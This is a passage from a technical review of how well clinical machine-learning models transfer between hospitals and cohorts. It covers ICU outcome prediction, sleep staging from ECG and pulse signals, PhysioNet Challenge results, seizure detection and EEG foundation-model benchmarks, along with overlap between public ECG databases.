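|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUMCdb | 0.839 | 0.746 | 0.776 | 0.787 |
| HiRID | 0.753 | 0.859 | 0.730 | 0.756 |
| eICU | 0.825 | 0.800 | 0.856 | 0.848 |
| MIMIC | 0.816 | 0.808 | 0.821 | 0.869 |
| The three other sources | 0.827 | 0.785 | 0.828 | 0.839 |
| All four | 0.842 | 0.864 | 0.850 | 0.869 |

Models trained on the two American datasets transferred better than models trained on the two European ones, especially to the other American dataset. Variety among hospitals can't be the whole reason, since MIMIC comes from a single hospital and models trained on it did about as well as those trained on eICU.

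**Acute kidney injury**

| Trained on | AUMCdb | HiRID | eICU | MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUMCdb | 0.885 | 0.645 | 0.675 | 0.766 |
| HiRID | 0.704 | 0.826 | 0.640 | 0.641 |
| eICU | 0.866 | 0.707 | 0.875 | 0.848 |
| MIMIC | 0.884 | 0.709 | 0.842 | 0.876 |
| The three other sources | 0.856 | 0.683 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| All four | 0.899 | 0.815 | 0.863 | 0.873 |

The losses were largest for kidney injury. Rockenschaub and colleagues cite a fall of 0.210 when they applied the AUMCdb model to eICU, but their results include a larger fall of 0.240 on HiRID.

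In this table, no network trained without HiRID patients scored above 0.709 on HiRID, against 0.826 for the reference. Inconsistent labels may be part of the reason. Low urine output is one of the criteria for kidney injury. HiRID records the rate of urine output directly, but for the other sources the team calculated it from the volumes that staff had noted. If the two methods disagree, the same patient could be labelled as having kidney injury in one database but not in another.

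**Sepsis**

| Trained on | AUMCdb | HiRID | eICU | MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUMCdb | 0.753 | 0.672 | 0.598 | 0.673 |
| HiRID | 0.723 | 0.785 | 0.597 | 0.657 |
| eICU | 0.697 | 0.695 | 0.741 | 0.764 |
| MIMIC | 0.700 | 0.722 | 0.697 | 0.816 |
| The three other sources | 0.742 | 0.746 | 0.711 | 0.787 |
| All four | 0.808 | 0.801 | 0.744 | 0.831 |

Rockenschaub and colleagues conclude that pooled training roughly matches the best single source. Over the twelve tests, the pooled model scored on average 0.004 below the best single-source model. It did better on all four sepsis tests, worse on all four kidney tests and better on two of the four tests for death.

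A hospital would not know in advance which single source suits it best, so the fairer comparison is with a source picked at random. The pooled model beat a random source by an average of 0.05. Pooling mainly protects a hospital from choosing a source that suits it badly.

The kidney results also show that pooling can reduce performance. On eICU patients, a model trained on MIMIC scored 0.842, while models trained only on AUMCdb or only on HiRID scored 0.675 and 0.640. Training on all three sources together scored 0.804. The training procedure gave each source equal weight regardless of size, so the two poorly matched sources made up two-thirds of the training objective, which probably caused the drop.

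Calibration was often worse than for models trained at the target hospital, even though the team had recalibrated every model on patients from its training sources. The pooled models frequently overestimated risk in the held-out source. The death rate ranged from 5.5% in eICU to 15.8% in AUMCdb, so a model calibrated to the average of several sources will be miscalibrated in some of them.

### A stable score that hides a loss

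Rockenschaub and colleagues use their sepsis results to argue for comparing a transferred model with one trained on the target cohort. One type of network had an AUROC of 0.824 on MIMIC when trained on MIMIC and 0.769 when trained on eICU, a loss of 0.055. The eICU-trained network's AUROC on new eICU patients was 0.749, so comparing its results on the two cohorts would not have revealed the loss, evidently because sepsis is easier to predict in MIMIC.

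For AUMCdb, which has only 764 sepsis cases, the reference of 0.753 understates the attainable score. Training on all four sources gave 0.808. The model trained on the three other sources scored 0.742, which is close to the reference but about 0.07 below the attainable score. In eICU, which has 5,835 cases, adding the other sources made almost no difference.

### Algorithms built for generalisation

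Plain pooled training minimises the average loss (prediction error) over the training cohorts. Several algorithms change this objective to favour relations that hold in every cohort. Many of them add a penalty:

total loss = average loss over cohorts + λ × penalty

Suppose model A has losses of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.60 in three cohorts, and model B has 0.42 in each. Plain training selects A because its average loss is lower, at 0.40. An algorithm that penalises differences in loss between cohorts selects B if λ, the strength of the penalty, is large enough. An algorithm that concentrates on the worst cohort also selects B. The hope is that B will also be safer in a fourth cohort.

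Rockenschaub and colleagues tested five such algorithms on the twelve leave-one-source-out tasks. The table compares each with plain pooled training of the same recurrent network.

| Algorithm | What it does | Average change in AUROC | Best and worst change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | penalises differences between cohorts in the averages and correlations of the network's internal features | −0.007 | +0.030, −0.081 |
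| VREx | penalises differences in loss between cohorts | −0.038 | +0.071, −0.148 |
| Fishr | penalises differences in the training gradients between cohorts | −0.112 | +0.047, −0.203 |
| MLDG | treats some training cohorts as unseen and favours updates that also help there | −0.010 | +0.010, −0.061 |
| GroupDRO | gives more weight to the cohort with the highest loss | +0.001 | +0.015, −0.014 |

None of the five methods consistently beat plain training. VREx had the largest single gain, on kidney injury in HiRID, but made kidney injury predictions worse in the other three sources. GroupDRO was the safest, significantly better than plain training in two of the twelve tests and never significantly worse. However, the threshold was a lenient p < 0.1, which a few of the 60 comparisons would pass by chance.

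The algorithms probably failed partly because cohorts differ in difficulty. If kidney injury is harder to predict in one hospital, forcing equal losses makes the model worse in the easier hospitals without making it better in the harder one. Aligning the internal features of two cohorts can also erase a real difference in how sick their patients are. In addition, the algorithms had only three training sources in which to find stable relations.

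Ballas and Diou (2023) obtained similar results for heart signals in *Towards Domain Generalization for ECG and EEG Classification*. They trained networks on Chinese and German ECGs to recognise 24 diagnoses, and tested them on recordings from Russia and the US state of Georgia. They compared plain training, CORAL, three other published algorithms and their own network, BioDG, which feeds features from many of its layers directly to the final classifier.

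The next table gives the F1 score, averaged over the 24 diagnoses, for the larger of two network sizes. The averages come from the per-diagnosis scores because the paper appears to have swapped the summary rows between the tables for the two sizes.

| Training method | New patients, same sources | Unseen sources | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 31.1 | 19.5 | 11.6 |
| CORAL | 28.4 | 19.8 | 8.6 |
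| MMD, which also aligns features | 28.5 | 20.3 | 8.2 |
| RSC, which hides the strongest features | 12.8 | 9.3 | 3.5 |
| IRM, which seeks one classifier that is best in every cohort | 6.8 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| BioDG | 40.4 | 22.8 | 17.6 |

CORAL and MMD lost less performance on unseen sources than plain training did, mainly because they started lower, and they scored at most 0.8 points higher there. IRM lost the least, but it recognised only five of the 24 diagnoses. Ballas and Diou copied the settings for the published algorithms from the original papers, which mostly dealt with photographs, so better tuning might have helped.

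BioDG had the highest score on unseen sources, but its lead over plain training shrank from 9.3 points on the training sources to 3.3 on the unseen ones. It is a better ECG classifier, but there is no evidence here that it transfers better. The ECG comparison also tested only one choice of which sources to leave out.

For EEG, Ballas and Diou did test on each cohort in turn, using one dataset each from China, France and Germany. The models classified whether people watching film clips felt negative, neutral or positive. With plain training, accuracy was 71% to 76% on the training countries and 46% to 64% on the country left out. The published algorithms clearly beat plain training only on the German data, where CORAL reached 67%. BioDG was the most accurate in all three countries, at 52% to 68%. The participants were volunteers in an emotion study, so the results are weak evidence about classifiers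 for seizures or sleep.

A larger intensive-care study found a small benefit. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, used nine databases with about 400,000 patients. Their method penalises a model for being wrong in the same direction throughout a cohort:

total loss = sum of squared errors + (γ − 1) × sum over cohorts of (n × mean error²)

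Here n is the number of observations in the cohort. Setting γ = 1 gives plain training. A larger γ penalises a model that, for example, predicts too high a value for nearly everyone in one hospital. The penalty is zero if the errors in each cohort average to zero, however large the individual errors are, so cohorts can differ in difficulty without affecting the penalty.

The method lowered the squared error of tree-based models that predict creatinine, a marker of kidney function, by about 1% in four unseen databases and by about 3% in PICdb, which comes from a children's hospital in China. Even small gains can be equivalent to a lot of local data. Londschien and colleagues calculated how many local patients a hospital would need to train an equally good model of its own, and for MIMIC-III the method roughly doubled that number.

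The full gain depends on choosing the right γ. Londschien and colleagues chose it by leave-one-cohort-out testing on the training databases, which usually gave a value between 1 and 4. This suited hospitals similar to those in training, but was too low for the most unusual ones, such as the children's hospital. The training data also included MIMIC-IV, which comes from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-III in later years, so the MIMIC-III test does not measure performance on a new hospital.

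### Sleep stagers trained on several cohorts

Attia and colleagues built SleepPPG-Net2 to reduce SleepPPG-Net's drop in performance on five outside cohorts. They kept the pretraining on SHHS ECGs and ran a leave-one-cohort-out test across those five cohorts. The table gives median per-patient kappa.

| Cohort left out | SleepPPG-Net2 | Gain over SleepPPG-Net |
|---|---|---|
| CFS, adults | 0.74 | 0.02 |
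| ABC | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| HomePAP | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| SLEEPAI | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| CAP | 0.57 | 0.09 |

The abstract reports an improvement of up to 19%, which is the relative gain in CAP, from 0.48 to 0.57. The average gain was 0.05, and the average shortfall from the MESA score fell from 0.12 to 0.08. Among sleep measures that a doctor might use, the average error in total sleep time fell from 28 to 24 minutes. The error in the share of deep sleep fell only from 9.1 to 8.5 percentage points, which Attia and colleagues still consider too high.

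The source of the gain is unclear, because Attia and colleagues both added cohorts and changed the network. They added a layer that randomly alters the mean and spread of the network's internal features during training, to imitate cohorts that the network has not seen. Training one model with the extra cohorts but not the layer, and another with the layer but on MESA alone, would have separated the effects. The gains in CFS and ABC are also only 0.02, and retraining may have changed the older network's CFS score by at least that much.

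The extra cohorts together contain only 268 to 489 patients, depending on which one is left out, compared with about 1,850 in the MESA training set. If the extra data did cause the gain, its variety probably mattered more than its quantity.

*REVELIO* (2025) tests the variety of training data separately from its quantity. The models estimated mental workload in healthy people from body signals and eye movements, using data from several tasks and studies. The researchers cut the pooled training set to the size of a single source, so that only its variety differed. The varied set was significantly better than the best single source in one of eight comparisons, and significantly worse when the unseen task was driving. The same experiment on sleep cohorts would be straightforward, but none of these studies includes it.

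In *Holter-to-Sleep*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 6,811 nights of single-lead ECG from MESA, SHHS and MrOS (a study of older men). Kappa for four sleep stages, pooled over all epochs, was 0.701 on new patients from these cohorts and 0.744 on 709 participants from CFS, a cohort not used in training. Because the score was higher on the unseen cohort, the network appears to generalise very well.

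But CFS was an easier cohort for this network. Its participants were 41 years old on average, compared with 68 in the training cohorts. When Xie and colleagues trained the same type of network on CFS alone, it reached 0.792 on other CFS participants. The three-cohort model was therefore about 0.05 below this reference, much as the eICU sepsis model was on MIMIC. The reference may be slightly too high if relatives ended up in both the training and test sets, or too low because the network was trained on only about 500 nights.

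Xie and colleagues did not test a network trained on only one of the three cohorts on CFS, so the benefit of pooling is unknown. Their single-cohort networks also scored surprisingly low on new patients from MESA (0.518) and SHHS (0.486). Xie and colleagues suggest that heart disease in these cohorts made the ECGs harder to read, but Carter and Tarassenko's networks scored above 0.7 on MESA from the pulse alone, so the training may be part of the cause. The reported confidence interval for CFS, 0.743 to 0.745, is far too narrow because it treats every 30-second epoch as independent. With about 700 people, the true uncertainty is closer to ±0.01.

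### How much hospitals vary

Pooled training does not remove the variation in performance between cohorts. By the same formula, the predicted kappa in a sixth cohort is 0.48 to 0.86 for SleepPPG-Net2, compared with 0.35 to 0.90 for SleepPPG-Net. The range is still wide, and it should be a little wider because the five scores come from models that shared most of their training data.

Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018) had earlier measured the variation in far more places, using 50,106 stays from 46 eICU hospitals with at least 500 stays each (*Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*). They trained a logistic regression on half the hospitals to predict in-hospital death from the first day's data, and tested it on each of the other hospitals separately.

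Five-fold cross-validation on the training hospitals gave an AUROC of 0.854. Johnson and colleagues found that this slightly overestimated the scores in new hospitals on average, but they consider it a reasonable forecast. They do not say whether each fold contained whole hospitals or a mixture of patients from all of them. A mixture would test the model only on new patients from hospitals it had already seen in training, so it would probably overestimate performance in new hospitals.

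The average AUROC was a poor guide to performance at any one hospital, since the held-out hospitals ranged from 0.688 to 0.933. If a tenth of patients died, a hospital with 500 stays would have 50 deaths, and the standard error of its AUROC would be about 0.035. Chance alone could therefore spread hospitals of that size from roughly 0.78 to 0.92, but would be very unlikely to produce 0.688.

Calibration also varied widely. The ratio of observed to predicted deaths was 0.998 in cross-validation but ranged from 0.56 to 1.43 in the new hospitals. Recalibration on local patients can correct such errors, and it was the only adaptation that Johnson and colleagues made before comparing the pooled model with local ones.

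The comparison at the largest test hospital used 500 held-out patients. The pooled model's AUROC stayed at 0.849 because recalibration doesn't change it. A model trained only on local patients had an AUROC of 0.614 with 200 patients and 0.796 with 2,400. Results were similar at two other hospitals.

This seems to contradict Rockenschaub and colleagues, whose local models beat the pooled ones in all twelve tests. The results probably differ because Rockenschaub and colleagues had more local data, with about 20,000 stays in even their smallest source. According to Londschien and colleagues, a hospital with very few labelled patients should use the outside model unchanged, one with more should refit that model on its own patients, and one with a great many should train its own model without the outside data.

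### Cohorts unlike any in the pool

The number of local patients needed to reach each stage depends on how unusual the hospital is. In the most extreme case, Londschien and colleagues trained a model on about 400,000 stays from six databases, nearly all of them adults, and used it to predict creatinine at a children's hospital in China. Fewer than 100 local patients were enough to train an equally good model. Penalising disagreement between adult hospitals could do little about the difference between adults and children.

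In the published version of their study, *The Impact of Multi-Institution Datasets on the Generalizability of Machine Learning Prediction*, Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2024) added that good performance at a new hospital still depended on having compatible hospitals in the training data. They had earlier suggested that this explains why other researchers found little loss between hospitals within eICU. With 208 hospitals in that dataset, nearly every hospital left out of training resembles one that stays in.

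A leave-one-cohort-out test cannot reveal a weakness that involves patients or equipment missing from every cohort. For example, all four of Rockenschaub and colleagues' sources are from Europe or the United States, so their test cannot show how well a model works elsewhere. Similarly, the forecast for a sixth sleep clinic does not extend to a smart ring worn by someone with atrial fibrillation, because Attia and colleagues' cohorts include few people with that condition and use almost only fingertip sensors.

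## Hidden test data and checks on apparent gains

A test on an outside cohort also relies on the researchers not having used that cohort to make their choices. When the data are public, nothing stops a team from testing its network on CFS, changing a setting, testing again and publishing the version with the best score.

Suppose a team builds 20 equally good versions of a network, and each version's score on the outside cohort has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the team reports the best score, it will be on average 1.87 standard deviations, or 0.037, too high. In practice, versions of one network make similar errors on the same patients, so the real inflation is smaller. But even half of it would be about as large as SleepPPG-Net2's gain of 0.02 on CFS.

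This can happen without intent to mislead. Attia and colleagues measured SleepPPG-Net's losses on five cohorts and then evaluated its successor on the same five, so the first results could have influenced the second design. Research groups also copy designs that did well on popular cohorts, and those designs tend to do well there again.

Competitions avoid the problem by withholding the test data. Teams send in their programs, and the organisers run them on recordings no team has seen and return only a score. The organisers still have to limit the number of attempts, because each score reveals a little about the hidden data.

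### Sepsis, with one hospital hidden

PhysioNet, an online archive of physiological recordings, runs a yearly Challenge with the conference Computing in Cardiology. The 2019 task was to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from 40 variables in the intensive-care record. *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data* (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2020) describes the design. Teams could download the records of 40,336 patients from two US hospital systems, Beth Israel Deaconess (A) and Emory (B). The organisers withheld the records of other patients from A and B and of all patients from a third, unnamed system (C). Each team could make ten scored attempts on hidden patients from A. The organisers then ran each team's final program once on the hidden patients from all three systems.

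Each program had to decide every hour whether to raise an alarm. The score rewarded alarms from 12 hours before the onset of sepsis to 3 hours after, with the highest reward at 6 hours before. It penalised missed cases heavily and false alarms lightly. A perfect program would score 1, and a program that never raised an alarm would score 0. *Voting of predictive models for clinical outcomes* (Reyna and Clifford, 2020) gives the five best teams' results by hospital system.

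| Team | A | B | C, wholly hidden | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can I get your signature? (winner) | 0.433 | 0.434 | −0.123 | 0.360 |
| Sepsyd | 0.409 | 0.396 | −0.042 | 0.345 |
| Separatrix | 0.422 | 0.395 | −0.146 | 0.339 |
| FlyingBubble | 0.420 | 0.401 | −0.156 | 0.337 |
| CTL-Team | 0.401 | 0.407 | −0.094 | 0.337 |

All five scored below zero at C, so by the organisers' measure that hospital system would have done better with no alarms. The score for all patients does not show this failure.

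The programs' ability to rank patients seems to have held up better than their decisions. Reyna and colleagues found that, across the 88 programs that ran successfully, the order of the teams by AUROC was almost the same at C as at A (rank correlation 0.94), but their order by Challenge score at C had no relation to their order at A (−0.03). This is most likely because the teams had chosen alarm thresholds that suited A and B. Mishra and colleagues and Coppola and colleagues saw the same problem with ECG thresholds. But the rank correlation does not measure how far AUROC itself fell at C, so some of the loss may have come from poorer ranking of patients.

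Reyna and colleagues also warn that programs that had encoded one hospital's data-collection practices did worse on the hidden system. This agrees with Pike's results on observation patterns. Pike's experiments are stronger evidence because they changed the measurements directly, whereas contest entries differ in many ways at once.

Reyna and Clifford, the organisers, later combined 70 of the programs into a vote, which did better than the individual programs, especially at hospital C. But they built a separate voting rule for C when they already knew that most programs had failed there, so C was no longer hidden from them as it had been from the teams.

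### ECG diagnosis

The task in the 2020 Challenge was to identify up to 27 diagnoses from a 12-lead ECG. PhysioNet's *Classification of 12-lead ECGs* reports 1,395 entries from 217 teams, and official ranks for 41 of those teams. The team prna won.

The runner-up's paper shows how much a good entry lost. Zhao, Murphy and colleagues (2021) trained a network on the 43,101 public ECGs and report three scores on the Challenge's measure, a weighted accuracy that gives partial credit for clinically similar diagnoses. The network scored 0.684 in cross-validation on the public data, 0.672 on hidden validation data from familiar sources, and 0.520 on the final hidden test set. Of the 16,630 ECGs in that last set, 40% came from familiar sources and 60% from an undisclosed American institution. If the network scored 0.672 on the familiar part again, it must have scored roughly 0.42 on the unseen institution.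 (The Challenge's score is not an exact average over recordings, so this is only approximate.)

The team in twelfth place lost a similar amount. Its paper, *Potential of Rule-Based Methods and Deep Learning Architectures for ECG Diagnostics*, reports scores of 0.426 on the validation data and 0.298 on the full test set.

Validation scores are also an unreliable guide to which network will generalise best. Zhao and colleagues note that, among the ten best entries, the one that generalised best to the test data had the lowest validation scores for individual diagnoses. In Zheng and colleagues' sleep experiments, however, six models ranked in the same order on MESA and CFS.

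Labels in a hidden test set can still be wrong. Zhao and colleagues took 100 training ECGs on which their network disagreed with the label for left axis deviation, an unusual direction of the heart's electrical activity, and showed them to two clinicians. The clinicians agreed closely (kappa 0.92). One sided with the network against the label in 47 of the 87 cases where he or she reached a decision, and the other did so in 53 of 91. The sample contains only disagreements, so it does not show how common wrong labels are overall, but wrong labels in a test set would lower a good model's score in the same way, by counting correct predictions as errors.

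The 2020 organisers also told participants that they would reject papers about the contest that did not distinguish cross-validation scores from scores on the hidden data. For the runner-up's network, the two scores differed by 0.16.

In 2021 the organisers withheld two databases completely and asked for versions of each classifier that work with 12, 6, 4, 3 or 2 leads. PhysioNet's official ranking puts the team ISIBrno-AIMT first for every number of leads, but it does not show how much the winner's performance dropped on the two unseen databases. The 2025 contest moved to Chagas disease, a parasitic infection that can damage the heart. According to Computing in Cardiology's *The George B. Moody PhysioNet/CinC Challenge*, teams had to use ECGs to select patients for confirmatory testing, and the score on a hidden test set again decided the winner.

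### Seizure detection

In the PhysioNet contests, part of the hidden data came from hospitals that had also supplied training data. *Quantifying the Generalization Gap in Seizure Detection* (Dan, Shahbazinia and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a 2025 contest whose hidden cohort came from a single new site, an epilepsy centre in Denmark. The recordings cover 65 patients and contain 398 seizures in 4,360 hours of EEG. Three specialists marked the seizures independently and settled disagreements by discussion. Nineteen teams submitted 30 trained detectors, of which 28 ran successfully.

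Dan and colleagues scored the detectors by event, using the standard SzCORE rules. A detection counts as correct if it overlaps any part of a marked seizure, and it may begin up to 30 seconds before the seizure or end up to 60 seconds after it. The rules merge events that are less than 90 seconds apart and split events longer than five minutes. Dan and colleagues computed the scores for each patient and averaged them, so a patient with one seizure counted as much as a patient with twenty.

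The winner, a network called Sz Transformer, had an F1 of 32%. It found 37% of seizures, 29% of its detections were correct, and it raised 1.34 false alarms a day. DeepSOZ-HEM found 58% of seizures but raised 14 false alarms a day, and STORM found 99% but raised 290. In 15 of the 65 patients, none of the five best detectors found any seizures. A clinic would want to know this, because an average F1 doesn't show that a detector fails completely for some patients.

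It is also uncertain which detector was best. HySEIZa v1 had the best average rank across patients but an F1 of only 24%, and Dan and colleagues found no significant difference between it and Sz Transformer. They claim in the abstract that the best detector surpassed earlier methods, including commercial ones, but in the discussion they cite an F1 of 44.1% for the commercial program Encevis 1.7, on a different dataset with slightly more lenient scoring.

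Most developers had reported far higher scores for their own detectors.

| Detector | Developers' own F1 | F1 in the contest |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 80–90% | 3% |
| NE Illusion 1 (three versions) | 82% | 0–3% |
| Random Forest | 80% | 5% |
| Channel-adaptive | 78% | 7% |
| STORM | 76% | 2% |
| Gradient Boost (three versions) | 72% | 3–7% |
| S4Seizure (three versions) | 62–70% | 22–27% |
| eventNet | 22–52% | 14% |

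Dan and colleagues call this a generalisation gap, but part of it probably comes from how rare seizures were in the test data. The Danish patients had about 2.2 seizures a day. A detector that always finds 60% of seizures and raises ten false alarms a day would have an F1 of about 20% on the Danish recordings, but 57% on recordings with 20 seizures a day. Public collections often contain a high share of seizures because their curators selected the recordings. eventNet had an F1 of 53% on Siena, one such collection, and 22% on SeizeIT1, a set of continuous hospital recordings.

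Developers also used different scoring rules and split training and test patients differently, and Dan and colleagues did not train a detector on Danish patients as a reference. The table therefore shows that the developers' figures were no guide to performance in a hospital ward, but not how much of the fall came from the change of patients.

After the contest, Dan and colleagues turned the test into a permanent service to which anyone can submit a detector. This will allow later detectors to be compared with the first 28. But a team that submits often enough can tune its detector to the 65 Danish patients using only the scores, which brings back the original problem, though more slowly.

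### Recognising the database

Hidden test data can show that a model fails at a new hospital, but they seldom show what it learned instead of the signs of illness. It may have learned to recognise which database a recording comes from and to predict the diagnosis that is common there.

Suppose a developer pools 1,000 ECGs from a clinic where 30% of patients have atrial fibrillation with 1,000 from a clinic where 5% do. A model that detects only which clinic an ECG came from, perhaps from mains interference in the recording, can give every patient of the first clinic a higher risk. The first clinic contributes 86% of the patients with fibrillation and 42% of those without it, so the model's AUROC would be 0.72 on new patients from the two clinics but 0.50 at a third clinic.

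Zare (2026), in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, checked whether EEG models carry the information this shortcut needs. The study covers five encoders, which are networks pretrained on large EEG collections to turn a recording into a list of numbers. Zare left their weights unchanged and trained a simple classifier on the numbers to tell which of two datasets a recording came from. One dataset had 88 people, most of them with Alzheimer's disease or another dementia, and the other had 1,187 recordings from a hospital in Seoul. The classifier's AUROC was 1.000 for all five encoders. It fell to between 0.49 and 0.51 when Zare shuffled the dataset labels, so the method itself did not produce the perfect score.

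A perfect score is unsurprising because the two datasets had been filtered and cleaned differently. Zare therefore limited both to the same frequency range and rescaled every four-second window, but one encoder, REVE, still separated them with an AUROC of 0.999. Differences in patients, electrodes and earlier cleaning remained, and the test cannot separate their effects.

The test also does not show that a diagnostic classifier uses the information. A classifier could use it only if the training pool contained several databases with different shares of each diagnosis. A developer with such a pool can calculate the AUROC from predicting the diagnosis by source database alone, as in the example above, and check how far the model's AUROC exceeds it.

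### Negative controls for pretrained EEG models

Apart from dataset recognition, the checks in Zare's protocol are negative controls, which repeat an experiment without the factor that is supposed to explain the result. If the score stays high, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. The table lists each control with one of its AUROC results.

| Control | Explanation it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
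| Add stronger hand-made features to the comparison model | The encoder won only because its rival was weak | Alzheimer's against healthy: REVE 0.828, simple features 0.806, stronger features 0.835 |
| Give the same network random weights | The network's design produced the gain, and pretraining added nothing | Seizure detection: REVE 0.793 with pretraining, 0.691 with random weights |
| Shuffle the patients' labels | The classifier can fit anything, because the encoder supplies so many numbers | Seizure detection: 0.793 with true labels, 0.502 with shuffled labels |
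| Train the encoder further on scrambled labels | Any further training helps, even with wrong labels | Dementia in the Seoul recordings: 0.707 with correct labels, 0.704 with scrambled ones |

The last control is weaker than it looks because the two runs used different settings for the final classifier. Zare treats this control as descriptive only.

An apparent gain passes Zare's protocol if it meets four conditions: the encoder beats the best hand-made features, the difference is larger than its statistical uncertainty, the test data don't resemble the pretraining data too closely, and the pretrained network beats both the random-weight and shuffled-label controls. None of the six tasks met all four. Seizure detection came closest, but REVE's lead of 5.4 points over the best hand-made features, measured on only 23 patients, has a confidence interval from −0.4 to 11.2. Zare set the conditions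 after running the analyses, so they need testing on new tasks.

The outside cohort in the study consists of Seoul recordings from people with normal cognition, mild cognitive impairment or dementia. The cohort was new to the encoders, but Zare trained and tested the classifiers within it, so their training data included other recordings from the same hospital, and possibly from the same patients. Simple hand-made features reached an AUROC of 0.734, while the five encoders ranged from 0.527 to 0.677. REVE did better with random weights (0.667) than with its pretrained ones (0.570).

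I don't think this result is fair evidence against pretraining. In most of the other tasks, Zare rescaled the signals to a standard spread before giving them to the encoders. The Seoul signals went in unscaled and in volts, so their values were only some tens of millionths. To a pretrained network designed for values around 1, such an input may be almost indistinguishable from a flat signal. The fine-tuned versions of REVE received the same recordings in microvolts and reached about 0.70. Fine-tuning may account for some of that improvement, but rerunning the frozen encoders on rescaled signals would show how much of their deficit came from the units.

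### Pretrained models against simpler ones

Pretraining on EEG also has only modest advantages in larger benchmarks. In *NeuroAtlas*, Kontras, Osselaer and colleagues (2026) compared 20 models on 42 datasets with about 260,000 hours of recordings. Like Zare, they froze each pretrained network and trained a simple classifier on its output.

The seizure score was the share of events a model found across a range of false-alarm rates. A network with random weights scored 0.44 on average over seven datasets. Most pretrained models were within 0.05 of that, and only NeuroLM and REVE were clearly above it, at 0.55. The best model differed between datasets, so a team that had tested on one dataset could easily have chosen the wrong model for another.

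Kontras and colleagues then trained the classifier without any labels from the dataset under test. Every model lost between a quarter and nearly half of its score, and none matched the network with random weights whose classifier had learned from local labels. For seizure detection, local labels therefore helped more than pretraining. However, Kontras and colleagues randomised only one network, and the other designs might have scored higher or lower with random weights.

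For sleep staging, the best models were networks that earlier developers had trained on labelled nights from other datasets. Most of their lead came from processing many 30-second windows together. When Kontras and colleagues restricted them to one window at a time, they did about as well as the EEG foundation models and general time-series models not trained on EEG. Replacing the simple classifier on the other models with a small network that processes the windows in order also closed most of the gap.

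*EEG-Bench* (Kastrati, Bürki and colleagues, 2025) compared three pretrained networks with two standard classifiers on hand-made features, over 11 clinical tasks. The pretrained networks were trained further instead of frozen, which should favour pretraining. The best pretrained network beat the best simple classifier on seven tasks and lost on four. The table shows some of the results in balanced accuracy, which is the share of each class that the model classifies correctly, averaged over the classes.

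| Task | Best pretrained network | Best simple classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal EEG | 0.838 | 0.722 |
| Epilepsy | 0.740 | 0.531 |
| Parkinson's disease, unseen dataset | 0.673 | 0.654 |
| Mild traumatic brain injury | 0.740 | 0.813 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.545 | 0.679 |
| Sleep stages | 0.192 | 0.671 |

Only the Parkinson's task tests the models on a dataset they had not trained on, and its difference of 0.019 is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The poor sleep result probably comes from the set-up rather than the pretraining. With six classes, 0.192 is close to guessing, yet similar networks staged sleep adequately in NeuroAtlas. Kastrati and colleagues suspect that some of the networks cannot use electrodes that were missing from their pretraining data.

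The seven wins out of 11 also depend on picking the best of three pretrained networks after seeing the test scores, whereas a hospital would have to choose one in advance. No single network was best throughout. LaBraM won on abnormal EEG but reached only 0.565 on epilepsy.

### Overlap between public databases

Pretraining makes it harder to tell whether a test cohort is new to the model. Kontras and colleagues say that NeuroAtlas cannot serve as a public scoreboard, because nobody can verify that a new model's pretraining left out the benchmark's public datasets. In Zare's study, the encoder BIOT scored 0.875 on a public seizure dataset that its developers had used to pretrain it, while the other four encoders scored 0.761 to 0.793. On a dementia task without known overlap, BIOT led the next encoder by less than 0.01.

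The same danger affects ECG research, where many teams train on the PhysioNet Challenge data and then test on a well-known public database, often PTB-XL. PhysioNet's description of the 2020 data lists PTB-XL's 21,837 recordings as part of the Challenge, and they make up half of the public training set. According to *ECG-Mamba*, the 2021 set has 88,253 recordings and includes the entire 2020 set. *Leveraging ECG foundation models in critical care* lists the other sources in the 2021 set as two collections from a 2018 Chinese contest, the Russian INCART database, an older PTB database, the Georgia database, and the Chapman-Shaoxing and Ningbo collections from China.

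A model trained on the full 2021 set has therefore seen PTB-XL. A high score on PTB-XL would reflect memorisation as well as skill, and further training on other data would not make the test independent.

Some of these databases also appear under other names. *Higher-dimensional embedding of time-series data for machine learning* uses 45,152 recordings from Chapman University, Shaoxing People's Hospital and Ningbo First Hospital under the name PhysioNet ECG-Arrhythmia Database. The 2021 Challenge set has 88,253 recordings, exactly 45,152 more than the 2020 set's 43,101. Both sources also list the same hospitals, so the recordings added in 2021 are almost certainly the same ECGs. A team that trained on the Challenge data and tested on the ECG-Arrhythmia Database might therefore mistake it for an outside cohort.

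Researchers can still use the Challenge collection for a sound test if they hold out whole databases from the start, as Ballas and Diou did with the Russian and Georgian recordings. Related databases, such as PTB and PTB-XL, which come from the same German institute, have to be on the same side of the split. For a pretrained model, the developer's list of training data has to be complete, and comparing recordings is a safer way to check for overlap than comparing database names.

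## Evidence from use in clinics and homes

Testing a finished model on new patients avoids the problem of overlapping databases, because their recordings cannot have been in its training data. It also brings in difficulties that archives leave out. Research staff fitted the sensors for most archived recordings, and curators dropped the worst ones. At home, people put on the device themselves, some nights' recordings fail, and the manufacturer may change the software.

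In use, staff also see the model's output and react to it. If they ignore its alarms, its accuracy makes no difference. If they act on them, they can change the outcome researchers use to judge the model. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would develop sepsis without extra treatment. If staff respond to the alarms and prevent ten of those cases, only 20 alarms look correct, and the measured positive predictive value falls from 30% to 20%.

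Measured accuracy can also be too high. Several definitions of sepsis count a patient as infected only if a doctor ordered a blood culture and antibiotics. An alarm that prompts those orders can therefore help create the label used to judge whether it was correct.

### A new database or a new device

*From wrist to heart*, a review of wearable and portable ECG (El-Medany, Birdi and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes between testing on another database and testing on another device, which papers often treat as the same test. Another database contains new patients, but their recordings may come from similar hospital machines, whereas another device has its own electrodes, filters and noise. Good results on another database therefore do not show that a classifier will work on another device, particularly if researchers imitate a wearable by taking one lead from a 12-lead hospital ECG.

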